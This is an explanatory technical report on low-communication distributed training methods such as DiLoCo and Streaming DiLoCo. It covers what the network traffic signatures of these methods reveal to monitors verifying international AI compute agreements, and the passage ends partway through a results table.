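# Low-communication distributed training and the detection of AI training from network traffic

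## What network traffic reveals about ordinary AI training

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training one AI model on groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. In ordinary training, the chips exchange very large amounts of data in regular bursts. Researchers have therefore proposed checking compliance with future AI agreements by measuring the traffic between machines, without reading it, and inferring from its amount and timing whether someone is training a large model. A method that cuts this traffic by a factor of several hundred leaves a monitor with less evidence, and how much remains depends on what the monitor could measure in ordinary training.

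### Why detect training at all

International agreements on AI development are still largely hypothetical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the governments of the United States and China each wanting to verify the other's compliance. One goal is to confirm that a known data center is not carrying out a training run that exceeds an agreed amount of computation. They use this rule, which they do not present as ideal, because the size of a training run is sometimes a workable proxy for the danger of the resulting model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add the problem of undeclared data centers and argue that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably check.

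A monitor has to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The same chips do both, and the proposals discussed here would let inference continue, so detecting that chips are busy would not be enough. Preferably, the monitor would tell the two apart without seeing the owner's code, data or model.

### How a model trains on many chips

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values for them. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. For each batch, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. The software then works backward through the model to compute the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter,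 that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Applying that change is called the update. Processing one batch, from prediction to update, is a step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

Training batches are large. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a single batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long.

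A single chip has too little memory to train a large model and would take too long. A model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, and training typically needs four to ten times that much memory, while one chip has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

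Developers therefore divide the work, most simply by splitting the data. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. If each machine applied only its own gradient, the copies would diverge, so before updating, the machines perform an all-reduce, an operation that combines their gradients and gives every machine the result. They then all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

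In data parallelism, each gradient exchange is about as large as the model itself, because the gradient has one entry for each model parameter.

### What else crosses the wires

When a model is too large for one chip, developers also have to split the model itself. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few consecutive layers. Each chip passes its intermediate values, called activations, to the next chip, and the corresponding gradients travel in the opposite direction. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so chips must combine partial results several times per layer.

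Avesani and colleagues work out all three for the same small model, with 128 million parameters and twelve layers, on eight chips. In their example, a mini-batch is a portion of the batch that the hardware processes at once.

| Way of dividing the work | What it sends | How often | Size of each exchange | How far it usually travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 256 MB | Between machines, or between sites |
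| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per mini-batch, at every boundary | 50 MB | Between neighboring machines |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results inside a layer | Four times per layer per mini-batch | 50 MB | Within one machine |

The tensor-parallel exchanges come every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds and total about 2.4 GB per mini-batch over twelve layers, far more than the gradients. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance at realistic scale, with tensor parallelism producing more than 99% of all traffic in models of 39 to 145 billion parameters.

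A monitor will see hardly any of that 99%, because exchanges this frequent need the fastest and shortest connections available, and developers normally keep them inside a single machine. Data-parallel traffic is a small share of the total, but it can travel longer distances, so it is the most likely to cross a boundary where someone could measure it. Most monitoring proposals and most methods for reducing communication deal with data-parallel traffic.

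Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few specialized parts of the network, which may sit on different chips. Li and colleagues found the resulting traffic between chips only partly predictable, because the routing depends on the text, though it became more even as training went on. Copies of the model still exchange gradients under this design.

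### What encryption leaves visible

A developer can encrypt all of this traffic, and probably would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report, estimates that encrypting even the very fast links between neighboring chips would take about 3% of computing power, energy or board space, and lists protecting the model from eavesdroppers as one of the benefits. A verification scheme that needed readable traffic would require owners to give up a sensible precaution that has little overhead.

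Encryption hides what messages say, but not their size, when they were sent, or who sent and received them. Drawing conclusions from this information is called traffic analysis, an old technique in computer security. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted messaging app, where someone who sees only when messages go out, and how many, can learn about the user's sleep and social habits. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines traffic analysis of encrypted conversations between users and language models, where packet timing reveals which model is answering and what category of question the user asked.

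The useful clues to training are the volume, peaks, timing and direction of network traffic. Together they form the traffic signature, the pattern that lets a monitor recognize an activity without reading its content.

Volume is the number of bytes that pass over an hour or a day. Peaks are the highest rates over short periods. They can be far above the average, so two links that carry the same volume in a day can have very different peaks. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports peaks more than 60 times the mean, over intervals as long as five milliseconds, in a test network training a small image-recognition model.

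Timing covers the length of the bursts, the length of the gaps and whether they repeat. Direction covers the sender and receiver, and whether a similar amount of data comes back. An all-reduce moves large amounts of data both ways, while loading a finished model onto chips for inference produces a large burst in one direction. During training, each chip also exchanges data with only a few others, and these stay the same. A draft report by IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet standards, estimates that when thousands of chips train a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), only 0.57% to 1.5% of the possible pairs of chips exchange any traffic.

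### Measured bursts

The best evidence that real training looks like this comes from companies that run the networks. They have good reason to study the traffic, because a broken link can stop a job across hundreds of machines.

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud, which rents out more than 40,000 chips for training. In a 900-second record of one customer's job, traffic repeatedly jumps to as much as 15 gigabits per second, then falls to little or nothing. Traffic is low while the chips compute and surges at the end of each step, when the copies of the model synchronize. A step on this system typically lasts about 30 seconds. The instruments recorded only one-second averages, so the record misses the true peaks, which were much higher and close to the full capacity of the link.

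What Alibaba did with these records matters more for verification than the records themselves. The company cannot look inside its customers' models, so its engineers reconstructed the layout of each job from the outside:

1. They recorded the throughput of every network card over time and converted it into frequencies, much as one might pick out the beat in a piece of music.
2. They grouped cards with the same beat. Cards in a group very probably do the same job in different copies of the model, so the size of the groups gives the number of copies.
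3. Dividing the total number of cards by the number of copies gave the number of chips over which each copy is spread.
4. Small delays between groups gave the order of the pipeline stages, since the first stage always bursts before the second.

Alibaba's system infers a lot about a model from a record of throughput, but its task is easier than a treaty monitor's. Alibaba already knew that the jobs were training jobs and how many chips each had, and its customers had no reason to disguise anything. The system shows how regular training traffic is, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can distinguish training from other workloads.

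Li and colleagues found the same alternation in a 145-billion-parameter model. It came in blocks so repetitive that they could calculate the traffic pattern from the model's design before running it. They also studied production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips at a partner company, where communication took up to 20% of each step for one model and up to 55% for another, so the silent part of the cycle is not always long.

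Coarse measurements can hide these patterns. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese computing cluster built for developing language models. Its operators sampled traffic every 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second and probably hid the real peaks. Their switch counters also combined the traffic of every job in the same part of the cluster, so they could not attribute a surge to a particular job. A monitor that samples slowly can still measure the volume of traffic, but it loses much of the timing and most of the peaks.

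### How much traffic to expect

Volume is the easiest part of the signature to predict. Call one group of well-connected chips that trains its own copy of the model a worker. The average rate at which a worker must send data to the others is

average bytes per second = N × s / (H × t)

where N is the number of parameters, s the number of bytes sent per parameter, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the length of a step in seconds. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so H is 1.

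If a model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each and a training step takes 10 seconds, each worker must send 140 GB per step, an average of 14 GB/s. That comes to about 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million gigabytes) per worker per day.

Depending on the method used, all-reduce can raise this figure by a factor of up to about two. In the common "ring" version, p workers form a ring and each divides its gradient into p equal pieces. The pieces first travel around the ring while each worker adds its own numbers, until every worker holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then travel around again so that every worker gets all of them. Each worker sends p − 1 pieces per trip, or 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient in total. That is exactly one gradient's worth with two workers, 1.75 with eight, and close to two with many, which would bring the example to nearly 28 GB/s. This increase hardly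 matters to a monitor trying to separate activities that differ by a factor of thousands.

The formula gives an average rate, and the instantaneous rate will usually differ from it. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference summary of Alibaba's network for training, gives 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) as a typical burst from one machine. If the worker in the example had a single outside link of that speed, it could send its 140 GB in 2.8 seconds and send nothing for the other 7.2. A faster link would shorten the burst and raise its peak rate without changing the volume.

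A developer can also change each term in the formula. Sending fewer bits per number lowers s, and DiLoCo, a method in which workers train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, raises H. The formula covers only traffic between workers, and a run small enough to fit inside a single worker sends no gradients to other workers.

### The contrast with inference

Inference involves no gradients, so each copy of a model can take in text and return text without communicating with the other copies. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in network traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and also tests detection on a small cluster.

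In training, gradients at two bytes per parameter come to 1.342 TB per step. The machines holding a copy of the model must both send and receive that much, so with a step of about 10 seconds the total is over 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a unit of 72 chips, each handling up to about 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. That is 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10^6, so training needs about a hundred thousand times as much bandwidth.

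Scher and Thiergart had made a similar estimate two years earlier for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For their 6.2-second training step, the formula gives the same figure they reached, 131 GB/s in each direction. They compared this with 85 KB/s for inference, which is lower by a factor of 1.5 million.

The two gaps differ by more than a factor of ten, nearly all of it because the inference figures differ. In the older estimate, 128 chips together process 40,000 tokens per second, while in the newer one, 72 chips process 720,000. Some of that increase comes from the choice of model, since DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Still, the more text a rack of chips can process, the more traffic its owner can legitimately request, which narrows the gap even if training doesn't change. The gap is also narrower for smaller models. The 14 GB/s in the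 running example is about 14,000 times the inference figure for DeepSeek-R1.

All these numbers apply to traffic measured between complete copies of the model. Inside a copy, traffic is heavy during both training and inference, so the contrast largely disappears. A big model needs dozens of chips just to answer questions, and those chips pass activations to each other much as they would in training. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token passes from one layer to the next as a list of 16,384 numbers, which takes up 32 KB at two bytes per number, while the token itself fits in about two bytes.

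### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor can take measurements in three places. The first is inside a declared site, a data center that its owner has registered under an agreement and opened to monitoring. Here a monitor could put instruments on individual machines or on the boundary around each group of chips, and could know which chips sit behind each link. It could measure all four parts of the signature if the instruments are fast enough and the owner cannot tamper with them. It could also distinguish the network that connects the chips from the one that brings in datasets and carries out saved copies of the model, which Avesani and colleagues describe as distinct parts of a training cluster.

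A monitor's second possible position is on the links between declared sites. These links matter more than they used to because the largest clusters have begun to need more electricity than any one place can supply. IEEE 802 cites a Microsoft engineer's complaint that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a single US state would bring down the power grid, and it predicts that training will therefore spread across sites. Bandwidth between sites is scarce, perhaps a tenth of what the chips could use, so tensor-parallel traffic stays within each site and mainly gradients or pipeline activations cross between them. The links are convenient to monitor because they are few and their owners are known. But a monitor there can measure only the total traffic each site sends, including backups and copied datasets.

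On the public internet, the third position, a monitor may need no permission from the people at either end. It is also the only one of the three positions from which anyone could observe an undeclared site. The observer sees bulk transfers between addresses, with little to show what they are for. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes statistics on where its traffic goes. According to Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* (2026), the share going to and from large cloud companies and specialist AI clouds fell from 36.4% to 25.5% in one quarter and turned upward again in March. Although Backblaze is one end of all these transfers, the explanations offered, winter holidays and customers reusing data they had already downloaded, were still guesses.

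Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Monitoring internet traffic is not among the ten. For ordinary training the omission matters little, because each worker in the running example would have to send an average of 112 gigabits per second throughout the run. Few sites could sustain that rate over the public internet, and a developer with access to a proper data center would have no reason to try.

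## DiLoCo: synchronizing every few hundred steps

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces traffic between workers by making them exchange data less often. It raises H, the synchronization interval in the traffic formula, from 1 step to dozens or hundreds. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method in *DiLoCo* (2023) because a developer who cannot put thousands of chips in one building may still find several smaller clusters in different places, with slow connections between them.

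### Roots in federated learning

The idea of training copies of a model separately and occasionally averaging them is older than large language models. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, a way to learn from the data on people's phones without collecting it. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the copies. This method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronizing at every step.

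Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analyzed the same scheme mathematically for ordinary machines, calling it local SGD after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training rule. Stich proved that occasional averaging need not slow learning, provided H grows no faster than about the square root of the total number of steps. The proof applies to convex problems, whose error surface is a single valley. Neural networks have more complicated error surfaces, so a safe H for them has to be found by experiment.

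*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) added the last component of DiLoCo. Its method treats the average change in the copies as if it were a gradient and passes it to a second training rule, which can improve on simple averaging.

### One round of DiLoCo

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into an update to the model's weights. DiLoCo uses an inner optimizer, which each worker runs by itself, and an outer optimizer, which combines the workers' results.

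1. All k workers start with the same parameters, θ. Each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which sets the step size for each parameter from a running record of its past gradients. The workers do not contact each other during these steps.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its pseudo-gradient.
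4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients, usually with an all-reduce, to get Δ.
5. The outer optimizer uses Δ to update the old shared parameters θ.
6. Every worker replaces its own copy with the updated θ and starts the next round.

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the current one. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9, the fifth step is

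v ← 0.9 v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 (Δ + 0.9 v)

where v is the accumulated record of past rounds. If Δ stayed the same round after round, v would approach 10Δ and each update would approach 7Δ, so the shared model moves fast in directions on which successive rounds agree. With no momentum and a learning rate of 1, the new θ would simply be the average of the workers' models, as in federated averaging. That version did noticeably worse in their tests.

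A monitor watching the traffic between DiLoCo workers would see messages as large as those in ordinary data-parallel training, because a pseudo-gradient, like a gradient, has one number per parameter. Each worker keeps AdamW's running averages to itself. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these too, but that tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

### The 2023 experiment

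The main test used a language model with 150 million parameters and eight workers that synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500). The comparison covered 64,000 training steps and measured quality by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | Data and computation | Training time | Exchanges between workers | Perplexity |
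|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

With the same data and computation, DiLoCo beat synchronous training while exchanging data 128 times instead of 64,000. A single worker that processed the same data in small batches, one after another, produced a better model than DiLoCo but took eight times as long (last row). The synchronous run may also have been a weak baseline, because Douillard and colleagues tuned DiLoCo's outer settings but did not retune the inner settings for the synchronous run, whose batch was eight times the usual size.

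They then varied H from 50 to 2,000 steps. Quality generally fell as H rose, but slowly. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Synchronizing more often than every 500 steps brought diminishing returns, so they settled on 500.

These models had 60 to 400 million parameters, while the largest language models at the time had about a thousand times more. The runs also started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, though this head start mattered little. When Douillard and colleagues started DiLoCo from random parameters instead, perplexity got worse by only about 0.1.

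The company Prime Intellect repeated the experiment from scratch in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024). With eight workers synchronizing every 500 steps, it reached a perplexity of 13.73, close to the 13.68 of synchronous training but without the advantage that DeepMind had reported. At 1.1 billion parameters, four workers using the same interval fell further behind synchronous training, at 11.14 against 10.52. Shortening the interval to 125 steps narrowed the gap to 0.24.

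Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that the batch size was responsible. Their larger model used batches four times as big, so its workers processed four times as much text in the 500 steps between synchronizations. An H of 500 can therefore affect one run much more severely than another.

### Scaling laws

It matters more to a treaty monitor whether DiLoCo works for large models than whether it works for small ones. Developers usually study such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*.

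They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight workers. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of workers. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination of model size and worker count, and did the same for ordinary data-parallel training. Most of the runs used H = 30, far below the 500 used in the original experiment.

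The table shows the percentage by which DiLoCo's final loss was higher or lower than with ordinary training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and these percentages correspond to larger differences in perplexity. For example, the 1.1% in the last column corresponds to about 2.5% in perplexity.

| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
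| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |

Using more workers made the result worse, but the penalty was smaller for larger models. With careful tuning on both sides, the advantage that eight workers had in 2023 disappeared and a modest penalty remained.

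The last two rows rest on less evidence. Tuning models of 4 and 10 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Charles and colleagues trained each model with settings predicted by their scaling laws. The losses were within a few percent of the predictions, but that error is large compared with the differences between methods, which are a few tenths of a percent. The simplest of their fitted curves predict that four workers match ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters and reach a lower loss at 10 billion. In the actual 10-billion-parameter run, the loss with four workers was still 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. For eight workers, the curves cross at around 10 billion parameters, but the study has no eight-worker run at that size to test the prediction.

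The experiments support the claim that a handful of workers can train a 10-billion-parameter model at H = 30 with almost no drop in quality. Extending that claim to hundreds of billions of parameters and H = 500 requires extrapolating in both model size and H. There is some reason for optimism, because Charles and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models.

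They also found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same text, and so fewer synchronizations. This probably explains why they report cutting total communication by a factor of more than 100 in their largest runs, although H was only 30.

### Many workers and long intervals

For a fixed number of chips, using more workers makes each one smaller. Splitting 10,000 chips among 100 workers instead of four gives 100 modest installations instead of four large data centers. The DiLoCo scaling laws only cover up to eight workers.

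Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested DiLoCo with up to 128 workers on a model of 178 million parameters, with H = 30. With eight workers, loss was 2.4% higher than in ordinary training, and the gap grew to 16.5% with 128. The total batch size stayed the same, so each of the 128 workers trained on only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. A different way of combining the pseudo-gradients, which keeps a few strong directions from dominating the average, reduced the increase in loss at 128 workers to 9.7%.

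Much of the penalty arises before the workers drift apart. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, still found it when they synchronized after every step. AdamW rescales each worker's gradient using that worker's own noisy data, and averaging the rescaled gradients gives a different result from rescaling the average gradient. With 96 workers and a 512-million-parameter model, the penalty was 12% for AdamW but 4.4% and 2.1% for two other inner optimizers, SOAP and SPlus, each measured against its own result in ordinary training. The penalty again shrank as models grew.

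Both improvements increase the number of pieces a developer can divide a run into before the model's quality becomes unacceptable. That number has risen quickly, at least for small models. Neither improvement changes the traffic, because the pseudo-gradient is the same size whichever optimizer produced it.

Longer intervals also increase loss. In tests by Horoi and colleagues with eight workers, raising H from 30 to 240 increased loss from 2.950 to 3.008, or about 6% in perplexity. The increase was steeper than Douillard and colleagues had found, perhaps because Horoi's runs were much shorter. A run of about 6,800 steps has only 28 exchanges at H = 240.

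Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, trained a chatbot of about 550 million parameters through all its stages, with eight workers and H = 100 in the first stage. After the final fine-tuning on conversations and exercises, the ordinarily trained version scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the DiLoCo version scored 25%, the same as guessing. Switching to ordinary training after the first stage did not repair the DiLoCo model.

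This result may not hold in general, but if it did, DiLoCo would be much less useful than its loss figures suggest. The first-stage loss in this experiment was already 0.15 to 0.20 above that of the ordinary run, three to four times the gap that Charles and colleagues measured at this model size with a shorter synchronization interval. Acker and colleagues took their settings from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones, so poor tuning may be part of the explanation. They tested only one small model and acknowledge that the effect may weaken in larger ones.

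### Volume and peaks

In the running example of a 70-billion-parameter model, H = 500 means each worker sends its 140 GB once every 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes). The average rate drops from 14 GB/s to 28 MB/s, and the daily total from 1.2 petabytes to 2.4 terabytes. With H = 30, the value from the scaling laws, the average would be 467 MB/s.

At H = 500, the average is close to what inference might need. 

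That is about 28 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a rack doing inference, compared with 14,000 times for ordinary training. On these figures, a monitor who only counts bytes can still tell DiLoCo from inference, but the margin for error is far smaller, and a busy site with many racks could legitimately need that much traffic.

Peak traffic doesn't have to fall, because each exchange still carries the whole model. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exchange transfers as much data as one in ordinary training and needs the same peak bandwidth. The workers also stop computing until the exchange is over. A slower link lowers the peak by spreading the same 140 GB over a longer time.

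| Speed of the worker's outside link | Length of each burst | Share of the run spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 0.06% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 112 seconds | 2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 18% |

These figures count one model's worth of data per exchange, and a ring all-reduce among many workers would nearly double them. Ordinary training over the 10-gigabit link would be impractical because each 10-second step would require 112 seconds of sending data. DiLoCo makes such a link usable, and its peak traffic is 40 times lower than on the fast link. However, a developer who wants to keep expensive chips busy has a reason to pay for a faster link.

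Charles and colleagues simulated this choice for Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from Scher and Thiergart's estimate, with a step time of 26 seconds. If the chips can be idle half the time, ordinary training needs a link of 126.5 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with H = 100 needs only 2. If the chips must compute 95% of the time, ordinary training needs 323.8 gigabits per second and DiLoCo needs 33.9. In the second case, DiLoCo sends a hundredth of the data but still needs about a tenth of the link speed, because the whole exchange has to fit into a short pause.

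Prime Intellect's test across three countries shows the pattern on real connections. Jaghouar and colleagues placed four workers, with eight chips each, in Canada, Finland and two US states, and trained their 1.1-billion-parameter model with H = 500. The links between sites ran at 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers computed for about 67.5 minutes without synchronizing, then took an average of 300 seconds to exchange their pseudo-gradients, which was 6.9% of the training time. At two bytes per parameter, each pseudo-gradient was 2.2 GB, so the burst was long and its data rate low, averaging perhaps 10 MB/s per worker.

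### Timing and direction

DiLoCo's bursts are rare but regular. The original method keeps H fixed for the whole run, so the exchanges come at equal intervals if the steps take equally long. The fixed interval is more a convention than a necessity, and *AutoLoCo* (2026) keeps the two optimizers but lets the interval vary during the run. Hardware also adds some variation. In Prime Intellect's test, workers with the same type of chip took different times to finish their 500 steps, so the fastest had to wait for the others.

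The running example produces about 17 exchanges a day, so a monitor would have to record traffic for most of a working day to see the pattern repeat several times. A 900-second record like the one from Alibaba would catch a burst less than one time in five, and it could never catch two, the minimum needed to measure an interval.

Fast sampling, however, matters less for detecting DiLoCo than for detecting ordinary training. Sampling once a minute, as SAKURAONE's operators did, averages out the bursts at each step of ordinary training, so the traffic looks constant. A 2.8-second DiLoCo burst would still show up as one minute averaging 2.3 GB/s, surrounded by minutes with almost no traffic. The monitor would miss the true peak but measure the volume correctly, which gives a clue to the size of the model.

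A single 140 GB burst is weak evidence of training, because copying a finished 70-billion-parameter model to another site for inference moves the same amount of data, though only in one direction. Seventeen two-way exchanges a day, all the same size, would be hard to explain as deliveries of finished models.

The traffic's route depends on how the developer does the averaging. In an all-reduce, the workers exchange data among themselves and none of them stands out. Douillard and colleagues instead ran the outer step on a separate server. With the running example's eight workers, such a server would receive 1.12 TB per round and send the same amount, making it the most conspicuous machine in the network.

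Some workers may also miss an exchange. In one of the 2023 tests, each worker's pseudo-gradient had a 50% chance of being lost in every round, and when that happened the worker continued from its own parameters. Perplexity rose by only 2.1%. A monitor who expects every worker to appear in every round could therefore mistake one training run on a faulty network for several unrelated activities.

DiLoCo reduces traffic between workers but leaves traffic inside each worker almost unchanged, since the chips there still exchange data at every step. Instruments on individual machines in a declared site would still record the usual dense bursts, while instruments on the link between two sites would record one spike every 83 minutes.

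That spike is also a problem for developers, who must either pay for a fast link that sits unused almost all the time or leave their chips idle while a slow one transfers the data. Google's researchers returned to the problem in 2025 and began sending the model in fragments, at four bits per number.

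## Streaming DiLoCo: spreading synchronization over time

Streaming DiLoCo, published by Douillard and colleagues in January 2025, keeps DiLoCo's inner and outer optimizers but changes how workers exchange pseudo-gradients. Workers send the model in fragments, keep training while a fragment is in transit, and use four bits for each number they send. Each change affects a different part of the traffic signature.

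### Sending the model in fragments

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model's layers into P fragments and staggers their exchanges. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges. With H = 100 and two fragments, workers exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200, 300 and the second at steps 150, 250, 350, and so on. They send half the model every 50 steps, instead of the whole model every 100 steps as in DiLoCo.

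The total traffic stays the same, because workers still synchronize every parameter once per 100 steps, but each burst is P times smaller. Chips also wait a little less. A model computes its layers in order, so a worker can start the next step on the early layers while a later layer is still arriving.

Smaller fragments make smaller bursts but can harm the model. Douillard and colleagues tested several sizes and chose three layers per fragment. They kept that size for all models, so larger models have more fragments. Their 1-billion-parameter model has 8, and a simulated 100-billion-parameter model has 36 and sends one about every two steps.

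### Training while the data is in transit

Instead of pausing during an exchange, workers in Streaming DiLoCo keep training for a set number of steps, τ:

1. At the scheduled step, each worker sends its pseudo-gradient for one fragment.
2. It trains the whole model, including that fragment, for τ more steps.
3. When the average arrives, the worker applies the outer optimizer to the fragment as it stood after its previous synchronization.
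4. It blends the result with its own current version: new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version.

With α = 0, the worker would discard the local updates made to the fragment during the transfer, and with α = 1 it would discard the other workers' updates. A value of 0.5 weights the local and synchronized parameters equally.

Overlapping communication with computation reduces waiting but doesn't change the amount of data sent. It can also lower the peak transfer rate, because a transfer that can be spread over several training steps can use a slower link.

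The shared version is slightly out of date when it arrives, which could harm training. Douillard and colleagues tested overlaps of 1 to 20 steps on a 500-million-parameter model and found that loss rose by less than 0.2% for overlaps of up to 10 steps. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, going beyond five steps saved little time, so they recommend a maximum of five. They used an overlap of one step in their main experiments.

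This tolerance may depend on exchanging the model in fragments. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tried a five-step overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model while exchanging the whole model at once. Training diverged after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another.

### Four bits per number

The last change is quantization, which means sending each number with fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so a pseudo-gradient entry can take only 16 values, spaced roughly by powers of two. Workers convert the numbers they receive to 32 bits before adding them, which avoids further rounding errors in the sum. Sending four bits instead of 16 cuts both the volume of data and the size of each burst by a factor of four.

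Douillard and colleagues compared lowering the precision of values with dropping some of them, another way to shrink a message. On the 500-million-parameter model, going from 32 bits to 4 had no visible effect on quality. Setting some entries to zero was significantly worse, especially when the entries were chosen at random. Apparently a rough version of every entry is more useful than an exact version of some, at least if workers discard the rest. The DisTrO methods avoid this problem by saving what they leave out for later messages.

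In the running example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, the changes add up as follows, assuming 25 equal fragments.

| Method | Size of each message | Time between messages | Average rate per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 140 GB | 10 seconds | 14 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 140 GB | 83 minutes | 28 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 140 GB | 17 minutes | 140 MB/s |
| H = 100, with fragments | 5.6 GB | 40 seconds | 140 MB/s |
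| H = 100, with fragments and 4-bit numbers | 1.4 GB | 40 seconds | 35 MB/s |

Streaming DiLoCo at H = 100 therefore sends slightly more data than DiLoCo at H = 500. Its average traffic is still about 35 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a rack doing inference, so counting bytes works about as well as before for detecting training. However, the messages are a hundred times smaller.

### The Dolma experiment

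In their most realistic test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Dolma, a public text dataset, using two workers and H = 100. They compared the result with ordinary training on three amounts of text, the largest of which was ten times what is usually considered optimal for a model of this size. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of common sense (HellaSwag), physical reasoning (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

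| Training text | Method | Data exchanged | Loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion tokens | Ordinary | 441 TB | 2.67 | 42.1 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| | Streaming DiLoCo | 1.10 TB | 2.66 | 42.1 | 67.5 | 38.4 |
| 100 billion tokens | Ordinary | 1,767 TB | 2.52 | 49.8 | 69.2 | 44.0 |
| | Streaming DiLoCo | 4.42 TB | 2.51 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| 250 billion tokens | Ordinary | 4,418 TB | 2.45 | 53.9 | 70.5 | 44.2 |
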